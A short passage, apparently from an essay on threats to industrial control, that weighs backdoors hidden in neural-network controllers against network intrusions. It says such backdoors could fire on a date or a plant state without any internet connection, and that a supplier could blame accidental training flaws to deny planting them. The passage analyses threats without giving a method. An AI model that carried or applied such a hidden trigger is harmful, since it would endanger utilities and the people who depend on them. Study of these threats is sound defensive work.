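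Scale alone is a weak reason to choose a backdoor. The attackers in Minnesota reached more than 30 water systems in two days because the systems shared the same basic weaknesses. But utilities could disconnect their controllers from the internet once they learned of the attacks. A backdoor in a widely used model would not need an internet connection if its trigger were a date or a state of the plant, so it could also reach sites too well defended for an intruder to enter easily.

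The attackers with the most to gain are suppliers of controllers, states that can put pressure on a supplier, and insiders who help to train the models. They already have the access that an outsider would have to obtain. But the ordinary software around the neural network is usually a more reliable place to hide an instruction than the network itself. A manufacturer that can switch off its inverters remotely may not need to hide anything.

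A supplier can explain away a backdoor in a neural network more easily than one in ordinary code. The supplier would have trouble explaining code that shuts down a machine on a certain date, but if an investigator finds that a network behaves dangerously in one unusual situation, the supplier can blame a flaw in the training data. Networks that nobody has tampered with also learn accidental triggers, so the customer might never be able to prove that the trigger was deliberate.
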